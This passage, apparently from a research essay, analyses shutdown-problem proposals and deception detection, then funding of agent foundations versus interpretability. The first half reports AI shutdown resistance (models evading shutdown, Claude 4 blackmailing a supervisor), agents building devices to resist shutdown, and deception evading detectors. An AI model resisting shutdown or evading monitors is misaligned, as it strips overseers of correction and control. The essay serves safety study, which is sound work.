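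*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

E stands for expected value. The correction makes the agent's expected score after a press equal to its expected score without one, so the agent won't give up any ordinary score just to make a press more or less likely. After a press, it still tries to shut down properly, since the correction depends only on what the agent did before the press.

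### Why a payment is not enough

The agent should also build new agents only if they obey the button, and utility indifference fails completely on this requirement. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would lower the project's value from 10 to 9.9. Without that feature, the machines would keep running after a press, for a shutdown score of −100. That should be a strong reason to include the feature, but utility indifference adds a correction of 110, which brings the score back up to 10. With the safer design, the correction would bring the score only to 9.9, so the agent leaves the feature out.

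The example follows one in the paper, with numbers added. Soares and colleagues thought this failure would be hard to fix because the balancing itself causes it. An agent that expects full compensation for the consequences of a press has no reason to prepare for one. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but its agents act as if they had false beliefs and therefore accept bad gambles.

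The correction also gives the agent a reason to press its own button after bad luck. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score without a press would be 10, and the correction would give it 10 after a press too. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so raises its expected score from 5 to 10. A more capable agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome.

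Simpler proposals work no better, according to Soares and colleagues. Programmers could penalize deception, but an agent with a reason to mislead them would look for ways to influence their beliefs that the penalty didn't cover. They could also make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it learned from people. But suppose they told it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by expressing displeasure. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

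Even the meaning of "shut down" is unclear for an agent that is doing many things in the world. If an agent running all the machines on a building site stopped controlling them all at once, it might injure people nearby. If it had to clear up first, parts of the agent would need to keep running for hours or days.

An interpretability tool that could read an agent's plans might reveal that it intended to build the mechanical arm. That warning would be valuable, but the programmers would still need a different rule for rewarding the agent, or a different kind of agent.

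### What does Thornley's proposal add?

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different kind of agent, one that has preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Thornley doesn't try to make shutdown and continued operation equally attractive. "Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers one option if it always picks it over the other, and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

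Thornley's agent would still choose at random between a short and a long life after any improvement to either. If an agent instead valued the two lives equally, scoring each at 10, raising one score to 10.1 would break the tie, which is why the payment had to be so exact.

With some further conditions, Thornley proves that such an agent compares options separately for each possible length of life and ignores how likely each length is. It chooses *X* over *Y* if

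Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *u*(*X* | *l*) > Σ<sub>*l*</sub> *u*(*Y* | *l*),

where *u*(*X* | *l*) is the value of *X* if the agent's life has length *l*, and both options allow the same finite set of lengths.

Suppose the original agent, without any payment, still faces a small chance of shutdown by other means if it disables the button. If it disables the button, it gets −1 if people shut it down anyway and 9 if they don't. If it leaves the button alone, it gets 0 if they shut it down and 10 if they don't. Leaving it alone is better by 1 in both cases, so the agent does that. It may know that disabling the button would make survival much more likely, but it doesn't take that into account.

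The argument works even for an agent that cares only about making paperclips, as long as resisting shutdown requires it to give up something it values and it doesn't value resistance for its own sake. People could therefore switch a system off even if they had misread its goals or couldn't read them at all. Thornley also thinks developers can train this pattern more easily than full alignment, because it is much simpler than human preferences. They could then correct the agent's other goals over several attempts.

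Ignoring the chance of shutdown makes an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, plus another $100 if it survives to the next step. Stealing leads to shutdown 99% of the time, and working only 1%. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike illegal acts, which is reasonable if the damage is small or reversible.

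The agent may also still arrange to survive mainly when things go well. In another example, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only after good news. Without the robot, about 17% of the lives that reach the last step are profitable, and with it about 44% are. The agent compares only lives of equal length, so it counts this as an improvement and builds the robot. Thornley thinks such cases are unlikely to cause serious trouble in practice.

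An agent could also create new agents that resist shutdown. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to get help is to copy itself, and the copies would be just as willing to shut down. Making a different kind of agent would probably take a training process that people could watch for. This is more reassuring than utility indifference, but it relies on copying being easier and on people noticing the training, and it doesn't give the agent any reason to keep its successors under human control.

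### Training agents to be neutral

Unlike many earlier proposals, this one comes with a training method that researchers have tested. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a certain square delayed shutdown. An agent played many rounds in the same world without remembering earlier ones. In round *i*, the researchers multiplied its reward by

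λ<sup>*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup>,

where *n* is how often it had already chosen the same length of life, *k* is the number of available lengths, and λ was 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In round three, another long life multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember which it chose before, its best strategy is to choose at random each time and then collect as many coins as that length allows.

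The researchers tested the agents in 200 grid worlds not used in training. Two versions collected about 75% of the coins available for the length they chose, 11% and 18% more than comparable agents with ordinary rewards. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for how randomly they chose lengths. A language model that chose between written descriptions of possible moves scored 1.0 for collecting coins and 0.96 for randomness.

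This is good evidence that developers can train the pattern into simple agents and that the pattern carries over to new cases of the same kind, but it isn't evidence about the case that matters, agents capable of seriously resisting shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the coin score hides a large loss of usefulness. Even if delaying shutdown let an agent collect a thousand times as many coins, a fully neutral agent would do it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but they fear that an agent that reliably chose the longer life might resist shutdown. Thornley expects the trade-off to be less severe outside such games, because a real agent can never rule out any length of life. A neutral agent in that position would still give up $1 now to earn $3 later.

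### Do real AI systems resist shutdown?

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. In an earlier theorem of Thornley's, an agent decides what to do about its button before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad points out that a request changes the situation, because it is evidence that something may be badly wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also not want to ignore the request, and may stop even if it would otherwise prefer to continue.

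Thorstad concedes that AI systems won't always do what people want. But concluding that they would cause a catastrophe after an urgent warning requires a further assumption. This reply is weaker against the building-site example, because the agent neglects its successors long before anyone makes a request.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, assumes that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that fits the training data. Under that assumption, goals that favor shutdown in a new situation are no more likely than many others that don't. Thorstad thinks real networks generalize much better than this. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. Interpretability researchers could help test Thorstad's claim by examining what a model has learned about requests to stop.

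Current models sometimes avoid shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue in 88–95% of trials. When a user instruction told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

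Google DeepMind's interpretability team then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The resistance disappeared, so much of it probably came from confusion about conflicting instructions. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for another case Thorstad describes, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor canceled its shutdown.

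### Will a system keep its goals when it changes?

A system that rewrites itself or builds a successor might keep a goal that people want to correct, or lose one that they want it to keep. Theorists have explained the first danger better. An agent will usually achieve more of its goal if its future self shares that goal, so it has a reason to resist any change to it. Soares and colleagues point out that this holds even if the agent knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Thorstad replies that a real system may have many goals, and that respect for people's wishes could outweigh the others.

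Theory has achieved less on the second danger. MIRI's logical inductors come to trust their own future beliefs, but that result doesn't cover goals. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an off switch that the agent wants to preserve even when it can modify itself. The technique's adjustment to the agent's utility doesn't achieve this, because the agent won't give up even a little utility to keep the switch working.

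Thornley's agents have their own stability problem, because someone could exploit their missing preferences. Suppose such an agent expects a good short life. It has no preference between that and a particular long life, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between the long life and a slightly worse short one, so it may swap again and end up worse off than it began. An agent that noticed this risk might fill in its missing preferences and lose the property that made it safe. Thornley proposes training the agent to make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing the worse short life after giving up the better one. Some philosophers consider this behavior irrational, but Thornley replies that designers only need to know that it is possible.

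Interpretability researchers could help by comparing a system before and after each change. If they had found where it represents a goal, they could check whether that representation still existed and still influenced its decisions. But someone would still have to decide which changes matter. Suppose people ask a system to protect fish, and it also protects whales because it classifies them as fish. If it later learns that whales are mammals and stops protecting them, its behavior has changed, but arguably its goal hasn't. Measuring its activations can't settle whether its operators should welcome that change.

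### Can people translate an AI's concepts?

A safe goal is useful only if the system understands it the way people do. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) imagines trying to build an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a simple physical definition, yet he thinks nobody knows how to make a very capable system keep pursuing it. He considers truthfulness much harder, because people would have to define which translations of an AI's unfamiliar ideas into human terms are manipulative and what the system may honestly leave out.

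Soares writes in *A central AI alignment problem* that working out how to aim a very capable AI at all looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. If he is right, a tool that could find a goal inside a network and replace it would solve much of the problem, though people would still have to choose the new goal.

Soares doubts that interpretability will solve the hardest alignment problems. For it to do so, he argues, the tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after a sudden jump in the system's abilities, the system would need a design that makes it easy to aim at a chosen concept, and researchers would have to understand the system deeply enough to aim it. He is skeptical of all three, but he supports more work on interpretability and expects it to strengthen whatever other plan people find.

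He is also skeptical of eliciting latent knowledge, an approach that trains a second AI system to report the first one's knowledge. He compares it to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. Tools that decoded vision very well might become useless when humans began to think about abstract mathematics. A second system that could still interpret the first as its thinking changed would itself have to be very capable, and people would need some other reason to trust its reports.

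This argument depends heavily on a sudden jump in abilities. Soares expects a system to gain many abilities outside ordinary training, much as humans gained most of theirs from culture and textbooks rather than genes. If abilities grow more gradually, researchers could keep updating their tools and check new translations against older ones.

Natural abstractions research is the main theoretical attempt to show that translation is possible. Soares thinks it would address one of the hardest problems if it succeeded, though he doubts its central guess is true. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation under certain conditions. Temperature in a simple gas meets those conditions, but the theorem can't show that a concept such as well-being does.

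Interpretability researchers could look for such concepts in trained networks and check how often the conditions hold. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders already describe activations in ordinary sentences, but a description may use a familiar word for a concept that differs from ours in rare, important cases.

### What should a deception detector look for?

Many people hope interpretability will reveal an AI system that is only pretending to be safe. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that researchers don't know what to look for. One strategy is to list all of a network's features and check for dangerous ones, but a feature that responds to guns could belong to a model that plans to use them or to one that warns people about them. Segerie compares features to atoms, since knowing which atoms something contains is little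 help in judging whether it is dangerous.

The abilities that matter are also combinations of many ordinary ones. A model may work out that it is in a test by combining the date, its location and what its users want, and a developer who removed those features would make the model less useful. Some of a system's reasoning may also happen outside the network. In one of Segerie's examples, an AI looks up a recipe and follows it, so nobody could fully explain its actions from the network alone.

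Searching a deceptive model for a plan to deceive may find nothing, because the plan may not exist yet. Segerie quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a model could behave well simply because it has concluded that this is a good general strategy when someone is watching. It need not have worked out what it would do with a chance to seize power, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for finding itself in a jungle.

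Definitions also become less reliable when developers train against them. If developers penalize every activation pattern that a detector flags, training may remove the deception or move it to patterns the detector misses. Soares and colleagues found the same problem with penalties for deception in 2015. The problem is less serious if developers use the detector only to check a finished model.

Theorists have not supplied the missing definitions. The world-model theorem by Richens and colleagues takes the agent's goals as given, and some formal definitions of an agent are so broad that they cover any system that receives and emits symbols. A definition of deception would probably have to cover what a system believes, what it expects people to believe as a result of its actions, and whether it acts because of that expectation. Each part needs its own test, and cases such as role-play or a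 true statement chosen to mislead are hard to classify.

Interpretability researchers can study honesty without a perfect definition of it. They can train an honesty probe on clear examples and see how it classifies the awkward cases. But the probe is trained on the judgments of whoever labeled the examples, so a high score shows only that its classifications match those judgments.

Negative results are even harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and a detector never raises a false alarm. If the detector catches 95% of deceptive models and finds nothing in this one, that chance falls to about 0.6%. If it catches only half, the chance is still about 5%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on models in which they have planted deception, but nobody knows the rate for deception that arose naturally in a more capable system.

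### How good are the replies?

Part of Segerie's essay is now out of date. Segerie wrote that interpretability had taught people nothing about deception, and that developers would be far more likely to discover a deceptive model through ordinary prompting. Anthropic has since used interpretability to detect a model recognizing tests without saying so, which is closely related to finding a hidden goal, though not the same. Segerie also admitted to deliberately overstating some claims to provoke discussion.

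The most pessimistic view is that deception could be impossible to detect even in principle. Vaintrob (2025), in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepts that a network's weights could probably hide deceptive behavior so well that nobody could tell it from harmless randomness, as good encryption makes a message look random. But developers find networks by training, which produces only algorithms that can be learned gradually. Vaintrob expects such algorithms to be much less well hidden than the worst case allows, and thinks methods for avoiding this kind of deception are almost certainly possible.

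This is a good answer to an impossibility argument, since the existence of unbreakable ciphers doesn't mean that training will happen to produce one. It is less reassuring about a system capable enough to conceal its reasoning deliberately, because that system could use a known cipher rather than learn one by chance. It also leaves open which methods would work and what to look for.

Potts disputes a related claim, that large networks are too complicated to explain. Biologists haven't given up on explaining living things, and he thinks neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and can inspect every part. He is right that complexity alone is no reason to stop. But a biologist who understood every cell in an animal would still need to know what counts as lying before deciding whether the animal could lie.

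In a comment on Segerie's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to judging new science by listing its expected uses, because breakthroughs create possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. The point is fair, but it supports agent foundations as much as interpretability.

Defenders of interpretability can point out that agent foundations hasn't solved these problems either. In their 2015 paper, Soares and colleagues found no rule that met all their requirements, and the agent in Thornley's proposal ten years later was still reckless and might build a robot to resist shutdown. A funder who moved money from interpretability to theory would fund more attempts at these problems, with no assurance that any would succeed.

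The retort is correct, but it understates what theorists have done. They showed why an obvious fix fails, which is useful to know before anyone relies on it. Their theorems also led Thornley to drop the assumption that an agent must be able to rank every pair of outcomes. He used tools from economics and philosophy, and Cullen and colleagues then tested his idea with ordinary machine learning. Researchers who only examined existing models would have had little reason to train an agent with such unusual preferences.

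### Which problems need theory?

How much an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors under human control is a conceptual question. Sacrificing nothing leads to the runaway machinery on the building site, while an agent willing to sacrifice everything could spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that people can still turn it off. Experiments on a network can't determine the right balance, but they can show whether a trained agent keeps to the balance its designers chose. Deciding what counts as deception is also mainly conceptual, but researchers can improve a definition by testing it on real models and seeing which cases it gets wrong.

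Researchers have to answer other questions by experiment, including why a particular model avoided shutdown, whether neutral training still works on much more capable agents, and whether ordinary training ever hides deception as thoroughly as encryption could. Better theory might suggest which experiments to run, and interpretability can help separate explanations that predict the same behavior, such as confusion and a goal of continuing to run.

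Goal stability and translation between concepts need both theory and interpretability. Theorists have to define which changes preserve a goal and when one concept is close enough to another to stand in for it. Interpretability researchers then have to find the goals and concepts that networks contain, which may not fit the theorists' categories.

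## Is theoretical research underfunded today?

Agent foundations is probably underfunded, but only by some millions of dollars a year, because few people are ready to do the work. The case for giving more money to theory about trained networks is weaker now that Resolution has its $160 million grant. A funder can think interpretability is the more promising field and still agree that agent foundations is underfunded, because interpretability may already have so much money that the next dollar does more good elsewhere.

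### How to compare the next dollar

Suppose that a field produces the same additional value each time spending on it doubles. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $50 million to $100 million. If *I* and *T* are yearly spending on interpretability and theory in millions of dollars, the total value is

*p* ln *I* + *q* ln *T*,

where *p* and *q* measure how promising the two fields are. Another million adds about *p*/*I* if it goes to interpretability and *q*/*T* if it goes to theory. The funder has found the best split when these are equal, which happens when *I*/*T* = *p*/*q*. A field that is ten times as promising should therefore get ten times as much money, and the other field should still get some.

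For example, if *p* is 10, *q* is 1 and the budget is $110 million, the best split is $100 million for interpretability and $10 million for theory. If theory gets only $5 million, the next million adds 0.2 if spent on theory and 0.095 if spent on interpretability, so theory is the better choice. If theory gets $20 million, those figures become 0.05 and 0.11, and interpretability is the better choice.

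Doubts about theory reduce its share of funding without eliminating it. If a funder thinks theory has a 10% chance of being as promising as interpretability and a 90% chance of being worthless, then theory is on average a tenth as promising, which leads to the same $10 million.

It is hard to tell how far actual spending is from any such split between interpretability and theory. Arb Research's headcount estimates imply that the two main interpretability agendas it counted have between 2 and 21 people for each person on the theory agendas. A funder who thinks the right ratio is ten to one can't tell from that range which field is short of money.

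### What if companies already pay for interpretability?

AI companies employ many interpretability researchers, and in the model only a field's total spending matters, whoever provides it. Under the same assumptions as before, the table shows how philanthropists should divide their $110 million as company spending on interpretability rises.

| Company spending on interpretability | Philanthropy for interpretability | Philanthropy for theory |
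|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 million | $10 million |
| $220 million | $80 million | $30 million |
| $550 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| $1.1 billion | $0 | $110 million |

In the case shown in the last row, philanthropists should give everything to the field they consider ten times less promising. Daniel Dewey raised a similar consideration in 2017, when he noted that probably nobody else would fund MIRI's work.

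Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. The table also counts a company's dollar the same as a donated one, although company teams may choose problems that matter for their products, and outsiders can't easily check what a company finds in its own models. If a company's dollar were worth half as much, $1.1 billion would count as $550 million, and philanthropists should split their money almost evenly.

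### Thresholds and scarce theorists

The logarithm makes the first dollars in a field look extremely valuable, which is wrong if researchers need a large group to achieve anything. Suppose theory produces nothing on less than $20 million a year, and is worth ln *T* at or above that level. A $10 million grant would then achieve nothing, so the funder should give either nothing or at least $20 million. Giving $20 million adds 3.0 to the value of theory and subtracts 2.0 from the value of interpretability, so it is worthwhile. If the threshold were $40 million, the gain would be 3.7 and the loss 4.5, so the funder should give theory nothing.

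If a field has a threshold, funders can therefore be justified in giving it nothing, which is never true in the basic model. The threshold for agent foundations is probably low, because theorists need little equipment and pairs of researchers have produced results.

Few qualified theorists may be available, however. If there are 30 and each costs $200,000 a year, they can use only $6 million a year. More money would raise their salaries or pay less capable people, so a funder should spend the rest on training or on other fields. The number of theorists also depends on whether funding lasts several years, since someone with a doctorate in physics is unlikely to change careers for a six-month grant.

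### Wentworth's streetlight argument

A funder who uses this model still has to judge how promising each field is. John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, thinks people in alignment make this judgment badly. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares them to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most researchers choose problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not the solutions would help humanity survive.

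His main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and switches to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems and produces some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If Alice had continued, funders would have seen no output and might have ended her grant. This can happen even if everyone is honest and sensible. Funders reward progress because they can see it, whereas they can hardly measure how Bob's work affects humanity's chances of survival.

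This selection works quickly. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and funders renew grants only for those who produced results that year. If 20% of the people on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones produce results each year, then after two years 4 people are still working on hard problems and 64 on easy ones. This 16 to 1 ratio reflects only how fast each kind of problem produces results. As Wentworth acknowledges, the easy problems could still be the right ones to work on.

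Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A third researcher, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether people could manage without reliable sensors, sees no way to start, and turns back to an easier problem. She finds a justification only afterward, for instance that her work will help with near-term AI, which can solve the harder problem later. He also thinks company leaders tend to adopt whichever expert's view of the risks is easiest to reconcile with racing to build advanced AI.

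He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because he has found that physicists often see how to approach the hard problems. He would let them form a community mostly separate from the existing one. He blames the current situation largely on recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

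### How convincing is it?

Some researchers recognized this mechanism from their own experience. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, one wrote that short grants had made visible progress important, which delayed their decision to stop chasing publications. Wentworth's account of recruitment had less support. Another commenter reported that only about 20% of recent participants in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, were undergraduates, and that fewer applicants came through student groups than through personal recommendations or posts on X.

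A deeper problem is that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. One critic pointed out that the lists of hard problems Wentworth relies on differ, so most people must be wrong about what matters. A researcher who refuses to be distracted may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The critic guessed that this had historically been as big a problem in alignment as the drift toward easy work.

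A later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that much of what Wentworth criticizes is correct prioritization by tractability. This is a fair point under the model, since a problem that nobody can make progress on is not a promising use of money, however important it is. But tractability has to mean progress toward safety, so Bob's results count only if they contribute to it, and being easy to produce isn't evidence that they do.

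Leo Gao pointed to the history of AI. Many experts on language and vision once insisted that neural networks imitated understanding without making progress toward it, and some still believed this long after GPT models appeared. Work that seems to avoid the central problem can therefore lead to its solution. Gao thought interpretability might be such work, though it might also be a dead end.

Wentworth considers most interpretability work poor, but he thinks its incentives are not too bad and that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as long as they seem to have. So he mainly criticizes other kinds of empirical work. His concern that interpretability is too slow also applies to most theory. His argument gives funders a reason to distrust visible progress, but only a weak reason to move money from interpretability to agent foundations.

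Several commenters suggested that researchers publish their failures, which would be a cheap improvement. If Alice wrote down what she learned about why her problem is hard, the next person could start from there, and a funder would have something to judge her by.

### Should grantmakers ask for less proof?

Some people want grantmakers to fund talented young researchers with no questions asked, because someone with an original idea often can't show in advance that it is good. A researcher who had benefited from early support replied that funders had already tried something similar, through grants for changing careers and for continuing research after a training program, and that relatively little seemed to have come of it. The researcher considered this only weak evidence against the approach, since everyone had known that the chance of success was low.

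That caution is reasonable because, if one such grant in 200 led to a breakthrough, a funder who made 100 of them would have about a 61% chance of seeing none. But a funder can't wait forever, and other ways of spending the money are also worth trying.

Another participant thought those grants had been the wrong kind. In this participant's view, a funder who wants new approaches should support people for at least two years, ask for little output, and value a good criticism of existing ideas as much as a new proposal. Experienced alignment researchers would follow how each person's thinking developed and use that to decide whether to continue the support. The funder might let each of these researchers choose five people. But the participant expected technical alignment to be too hard, and would rather have spent the money on delaying advanced AI.

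Long grants would weaken the selection Wentworth describes, because Alice would no longer need results within months. They would not be expensive either, since ten people at $100,000 a year for two years would cost $2 million. But established theorists might choose recipients who share their assumptions, which would make it harder to abandon a doomed approach. One grantmaker also doubted that long stipends would help researchers who had no mentors and no way to tell whether they were making progress.

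A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested testing research differently, by forecasting how much MIRI would like it five years later. Funders could then support illegible work without understanding it. But they would have to trust MIRI's judgment, and MIRI's leaders have lost hope in much of the theory they once supported.

Some researchers worry that a lot more money would harm the field. One said that no funding would be better than public funding, because the incentives of public funding would ruin a field that already struggles to recognize progress. Another replied that even a very inefficient system usually produces more than a few uncorrupted hobbyists do, and that 300 perfectly coordinated people would accomplish less against cancer than the existing research system does. The reply is convincing for cancer, where researchers can eventually see whether patients live longer. Agent foundations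 has no comparable outcome, so growth there is more likely to produce papers that lead nowhere.

### Is money or people the constraint?

MIRI did not close its agent foundations team for lack of money. About six months after the closure, MIRI reported no urgent need for funds. It had two years of reserves, more than it had typically held when it ran fundraisers. It planned to spend more in 2025 than in 2024, mainly to expand its communications and governance work. It could probably have afforded a small theory team if its leaders had believed in the research.

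Those reserves did not help the researchers who left. AFFINE, the network that later ran a seminar for theorists, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of them and received relatively small amounts. Some, including Abram Demski, had to look for money individually. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, another theorist described spending months at a time working on the hardest problems, alone and unfunded, and burning out each time. The theorist felt let down by funders.

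These accounts show that some theorists want money they don't have. The accounts are weaker evidence that a well-informed funder should support those theorists, because unsuccessful applicants have more reason than successful ones to describe their experience, and the accounts don't include the funders' objections. Some of the theorists may also never have applied.

Some donors have noticed a gap too. In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS explains a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, which helps experienced academics from other fields move into AI safety. He writes that large funders had been moving away from both agent foundations and interpretability, toward applied research and basic research more relevant to governance, such as evaluations. This fits the rough count of Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2024, when most of the money went to evaluations.

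Kidd's reasoning resembles the calculation about company spending. If one organization had to do all the research, Kidd would prefer MATS's mix of basic and applied work to PIBBSS's more speculative portfolio. But MATS and the AI companies already supported the more conventional projects, so PIBBSS's choices made sense as an addition. Kidd gave only the minimum the project would accept, partly because PIBBSS had other support. Kidd also admitted not knowing how to evaluate such speculative research.

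PIBBSS had funding, but after two years Nora Ammann, who co-founded it and led it until June 2024, was not entirely happy with its research output. She had seen intriguing theories come to nothing because the researchers had no experiments or other feedback to guide them. She remained enthusiastic about theory, but PIBBSS began to look for projects that could make testable predictions about real systems. Her best example was Adam Shai's research on belief states in transformers, which PIBBSS supported as it developed.

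People who can connect theory and experiments in this way are scarce, and Kidd thinks they often take years to develop. A program to train them should ideally last 12–24 months, but MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. Few AI safety organizations are trying to hire such people afterward. Wentworth has also tried to train researchers and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. These researchers are therefore scarce partly because there is too little money to support them while they learn.

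Funders could investigate this by publishing their best rejected theory proposals next to their best rejected interpretability proposals, so that outside experts could compare what the next dollar would buy in each field. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has already published fictionalized versions of proposals it narrowly accepted or rejected, to show donors what additional money would buy. One was a six-month, $60,000 project on whether language models can tell what situation they are in.

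The number of applications is a poorer guide. Open Philanthropy described its 2025 call as partly an experiment to learn about demand for funding, but it also advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those with a high bar. One of these was conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and the funder's separate guide to its research areas placed research on agency there. So even if few people had applied to study agency, that would not have shown a shortage of theorists.

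### Reasons unrelated to the research

Funders sometimes leave an area for reasons other than the quality of its research. In 2024, Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, itself decided to withdraw from several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. It said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many causes, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It expected to leave significant opportunities unfunded.

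The announcement did not list the areas, and there is no good evidence that agent foundations was among them. People familiar with the affected groups have named wild animal welfare, the moral status of digital minds, and rationalist community building. Much agent foundations research appears on the rationalist forum LessWrong, so less money for that community could have hurt theorists indirectly. One critic guessed that Open Philanthropy would refuse grants to several leading agent foundations researchers to protect its reputation, but others disputed parts of this account.

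The withdrawal can't explain most of the decline in agent foundations, because MIRI had already begun to scale back its research in 2020. By October 2025, Good Ventures had also partly reversed the withdrawal and was again open to funding work on digital minds.

MIRI's own pessimism may have mattered more. A theorist whom MIRI once supported wrote in the discussion of Wentworth's post that when MIRI gave up, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. The theorist also thought MIRI had been poorly organized and had paid too little attention to earlier research. A funder could reasonably doubt a field more when its founders lose hope in it. But if poor organization caused some of the failure, a better-run group might succeed, and the founders' decision is weaker evidence against the field.

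### How much would it cost to correct?

A modest agent foundations program would now be cheap compared with the rest of AI safety. Twenty researchers at $250,000 each, including overhead, would cost $5 million a year. Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than $1 billion in 2026 on technical safety, security and bringing people into the field, so the program would cost less than 0.5% of that. In the logarithmic model, $5 million would be too much only if the rest of a $1 billion budget were in total more than 199 times as promising as agent foundations. Most of the doubts that funders have expressed about theory imply a far smaller difference.

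The calculation depends on the funder finding twenty people who would use the money well. If it can find only five, it should pay those five for several years and fund promising newcomers for long enough to learn from them.
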